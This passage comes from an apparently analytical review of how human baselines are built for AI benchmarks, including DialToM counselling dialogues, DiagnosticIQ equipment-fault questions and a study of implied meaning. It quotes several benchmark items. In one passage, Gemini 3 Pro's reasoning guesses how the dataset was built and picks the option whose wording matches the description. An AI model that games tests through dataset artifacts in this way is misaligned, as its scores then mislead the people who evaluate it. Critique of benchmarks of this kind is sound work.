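The researchers take this agreement as a sign that the distractors worked as intended. That is hard to believe of the donation item, because anyone who has read the chat can see that the donor doesn't intend to keep the $2. The workers had also scored at least 80% on a sample of the same task to qualify.

The numbers would be easier to explain if the options shown to workers were in a different order from those in the answer key. Three careful readers would then agree with each other but match the key only about a quarter of the time. Copying could also explain the agreement. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, but the crowd score is too odd to use as a measure of how well lay people understand these dialogues.

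*GAIN* (2026), which tests models on when to depart from a rule, has a more reliable crowd baseline. Seven workers judged each of 1,200 scenarios, with the same instructions as the models. The researchers added dummy scenarios that told workers which option to pick, and excluded anyone who failed them. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, and would probably also expose a scrambled answer key.

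### Two experts and twenty questions

Yadav and colleagues considered the second task too hard for crowd workers, so they had a licensed counsellor answer 20 questions from the counselling dialogues. The counsellor got them all right. One of the paper's authors, who has experience in assessing such dialogues, answered the same questions without seeing the key and got 16 right, or 80%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 80%.

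The paper describes a stark gap between people and AI. For most models, that is fair. GPT-5 scored about 15% on the full set of counselling questions, far below either expert. But Gemini 3 Pro tied with one expert and trailed the other by four questions. If two equally good readers differed on four questions, the chance that all four would favour the same reader is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

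so the counsellor's lead could easily be luck. The two experts are also as far apart as the counsellor and Gemini. Both were tested only on counselling, so there is no expert score for emotional support or persuasion.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It warns that small samples make baselines noisy. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 specialists and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This baseline is higher than a typical expert's score. On the 20 counselling questions, the same method would give 100%, while the two experts averaged 90%.

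### Whether the questions have one right answer

Yadav and colleagues treat the counsellor's perfect score as proof that the descriptions contain everything needed to find the answer. The other expert's four mistakes are evidence against this, and so are the disagreements among the paid checkers who reviewed 1,000 questions for the second task. These checkers could see the dialogue as well as the descriptions, yet the researchers kept only 523 questions after removing those on which the checkers disagreed too much. For counselling, they kept 136 of 400. On the first task, they kept 83% of the questions.

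The researchers blame the low agreement on distractors that closely resemble the right answer. But the checkers had more trouble accepting the real continuation (agreement scores of 0.24 to 0.37) than rejecting the distractors (0.57 to 0.92).

In one counselling item, for example, the client wants to fit in with friends at parties and finds drinking hard to avoid. In the real continuation, the counsellor asks whether the client's friends might like them less if they didn't drink, and the client replies, "I guess, I mean, since it's just there." In an invented one, the counsellor asks whether peer pressure makes it hard to say no, and the client answers, "Sometimes, yeah." Both continuations fit the description, and they differ mainly in what the counsellor asks, which the client's state of mind can't determine.

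The same is true of the item about the dollar donation. In all four continuations, the donor is pleased to support the charity. In the one that is almost certainly real, the donor remembers collecting coins for it at a childhood church. A reader with the dialogue has a clue, because the donor has just mentioned knowing the charity "since I was very young", but the six descriptions omit that remark.

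Most models scored far below 25%, which can't be the result of guessing, because guessing on 523 questions would nearly always score between 21% and 29%. Models that scored 6% or 10% consistently chose the wrong continuations. GPT-4o wrote both the wrong continuations and the descriptions, so the wrong continuations may match the descriptions more neatly than real speech does. Real transcripts also contain false starts such as "to-to", which might help a counsellor or a model recognise the real continuation. Giving experts and models the four options without any description would test this.

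Other experiments suggest that models do use the descriptions. When the researchers replaced the wrong continuations with extracts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's average rose from 16% to 83%, though matching the topic would account for some of that. They also replaced the descriptions with contradictory ones and added the option "none of the above". Gemini 3 Pro chose that option in 80% to 95% of cases, so it was not just recognising real speech. The Mistral model, which scored only 6% on the original questions, chose it at least 97% of the time when the descriptions were contradictory and almost never when they were correct. It could therefore detect when a continuation clashed with a state of mind, but could not identify which of several reasonable continuations had happened.

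Restoring the dialogue helped some models more than others. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 27.9% to 65.0%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 lacks the necessary ability. GPT-5 may also have kept choosing GPT-4o's tidier version of what people say next.

### Giving one model's reasoning to others

Reasoning before answering can't fully explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead, because GPT-5 does that too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also found that reasoning models don't reliably do better on theory-of-mind tasks.

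To examine the difference, Yadav and colleagues gave weaker models Gemini's reasoning on counselling questions, and the weaker models then scored higher. The researchers had cut the last five sentences so that the reasoning wouldn't state the answer, but the rest still compared the options, ruled some out, and could quote the right one. In one example, Gemini approves of a continuation because the client says, "Um, okay, so my asthma." A weaker model could answer correctly just by finding those words among the options. The higher scores therefore don't show that the weaker models had learned to reason about the client.

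In another example, Gemini infers from how people usually build such datasets that the description is probably an interpretation of the correct continuation, so it looks for the option whose wording matches the client's belief. This is a sensible way to pass a test, but it wouldn't help a counsellor predict what a client will say.

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so nobody can repeat its result through the public service. No leading model from late 2026 appears to have a published score on the second task. Guessing one would be risky, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 68 points apart despite coming out within months of each other.

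### Nine maintenance practitioners

The dialogues in DialToM mostly call for everyday knowledge, while *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests professional knowledge with questions that involve no conversation. Engineers had written 118 rules for monitoring equipment such as boilers, pumps and air-conditioning units. Each rule connects a pattern of sensor readings with possible faults or things to check. A program turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions.

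In one question, a chiller is switched off but has been drawing more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. The options are excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters and "excess equipment is on". The answer is the oil heater, because an idle chiller may heat its oil so that it can start safely. However, an expert who reviewed a model's explanation said that "excess equipment" could also be right, because the heater is equipment that is on.

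Nine practitioners answered 40 of the four-option questions without looking anything up. They averaged 45%, with scores from 25% to 67.5%. On the same questions, the 29 models scored from 25% to 80%, with a median of 55%. Seven models beat the best practitioner, the top one by five questions, but none by a statistically significant margin.

The chance-corrected gap changes a great deal with the human baseline. The last row is invented, to show what a strong specialist would do to the comparison:

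| Human baseline | Human score | Gap for the median model | Gap for the best model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average practitioner | 45% | −0.50 | −1.75 |
| Best practitioner | 67.5% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Imagined specialist | 90% | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The specialists who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience and professional certificates, but they did not take the test. The practitioners mostly worked in operations or monitoring, and none had a certificate in fault detection. De Silva and colleagues therefore claim only that leading models do better than practitioners like these, not that the models match certified specialists.

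Among the nine, experience made little difference. The best scorer claimed only "basic familiarity" with the field. The three people in that category averaged 48%, and the six with "some experience" averaged 43%. De Silva and colleagues see this as evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge that people don't gain from working with the machines. It could also mean that the questions partly measure agreement with the rule-writers' wording.

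None of the nine got 12 of the questions right, although the rule-writers had rated all 12 as entry-level. If everyone had guessed, the expected number would have been

$$40 \times 0.75^9 \approx 3$$

so the practitioners must often have shared a preference for another answer. Some of the marked answers are vague, such as "Larger AHU problem", where AHU stands for air handling unit. The leading model got 10 of the 12 right. It may know more than the practitioners did, or be better at recognising which phrase belongs with which readings. Giving the 40 questions to certified specialists who had not written the rules would help to settle this.

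A test with altered readings supports the second explanation. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above" became "below", and added "none of the above" as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 led the full benchmark with 73.6%, averaged over the types of equipment. On the altered questions, it still chose the old answer 63% of the time and "none of the above" only 21%. A model can therefore beat practitioners on the original questions yet often fail to check the readings. The practitioners didn't answer the altered questions, so it is unknown how many would have noticed the change.

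The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and there appear to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026.

### What people and models take a sentence to imply

Both benchmarks mark a single answer as correct. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) used an open-ended task instead. Two models from 2024, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, listed everything that each of 30 sentences states or implies, then reviewed their own inferences and rejected any that seemed unsupported. People judged the same statements and added any they thought were missing.

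Half of the sentences describe social situations. On these, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the statements as wrong and people rejected 7.0%. For example, if a sentence said that someone took soup to a sick neighbour, people might accept the statement that the visitor is kind, while a stricter reader would object that the sentence doesn't say so. On the other half, which are shorter and more factual, Mistral rejected 14.8% and people 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

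The models also answered more often than people that there was no clear relation when asked which of two events in a social sentence came first (33.3% of cases, compared with 6.7%). DREAM's birthday question also requires inferring times that nobody states.

For the social sentences, people added a median of 13 statements to Mistral's 9. About 34 people reviewed each sentence and the count appears to combine their suggestions, so it doesn't show that one person finds more than a model does. In *DialToM*, when models described a speaker's state of mind in their own words, an LLM judge gave even the best of them only 5.6 out of 9 for agreement with descriptions written by people. Choosing GPT-4o's description from four options is evidently easier than describing the speaker as a person would.

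The study also shows how much the choice of participants can affect a result. University students judged the social sentences, and paid crowd workers judged the factual ones. De Santis and colleagues included five obviously false statements in each questionnaire and excluded anyone who accepted one. This removed 1 of 206 students but 26 of 101 crowd workers, even though the platform's customers had approved at least 98% of each worker's earlier jobs. Participants were stricter about the factual sentences, but this may be because a different group judged them.

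Attentive people also disagreed when they reviewed the models' decisions to reject inferences about social situations. On average, only 65% sided with the majority.
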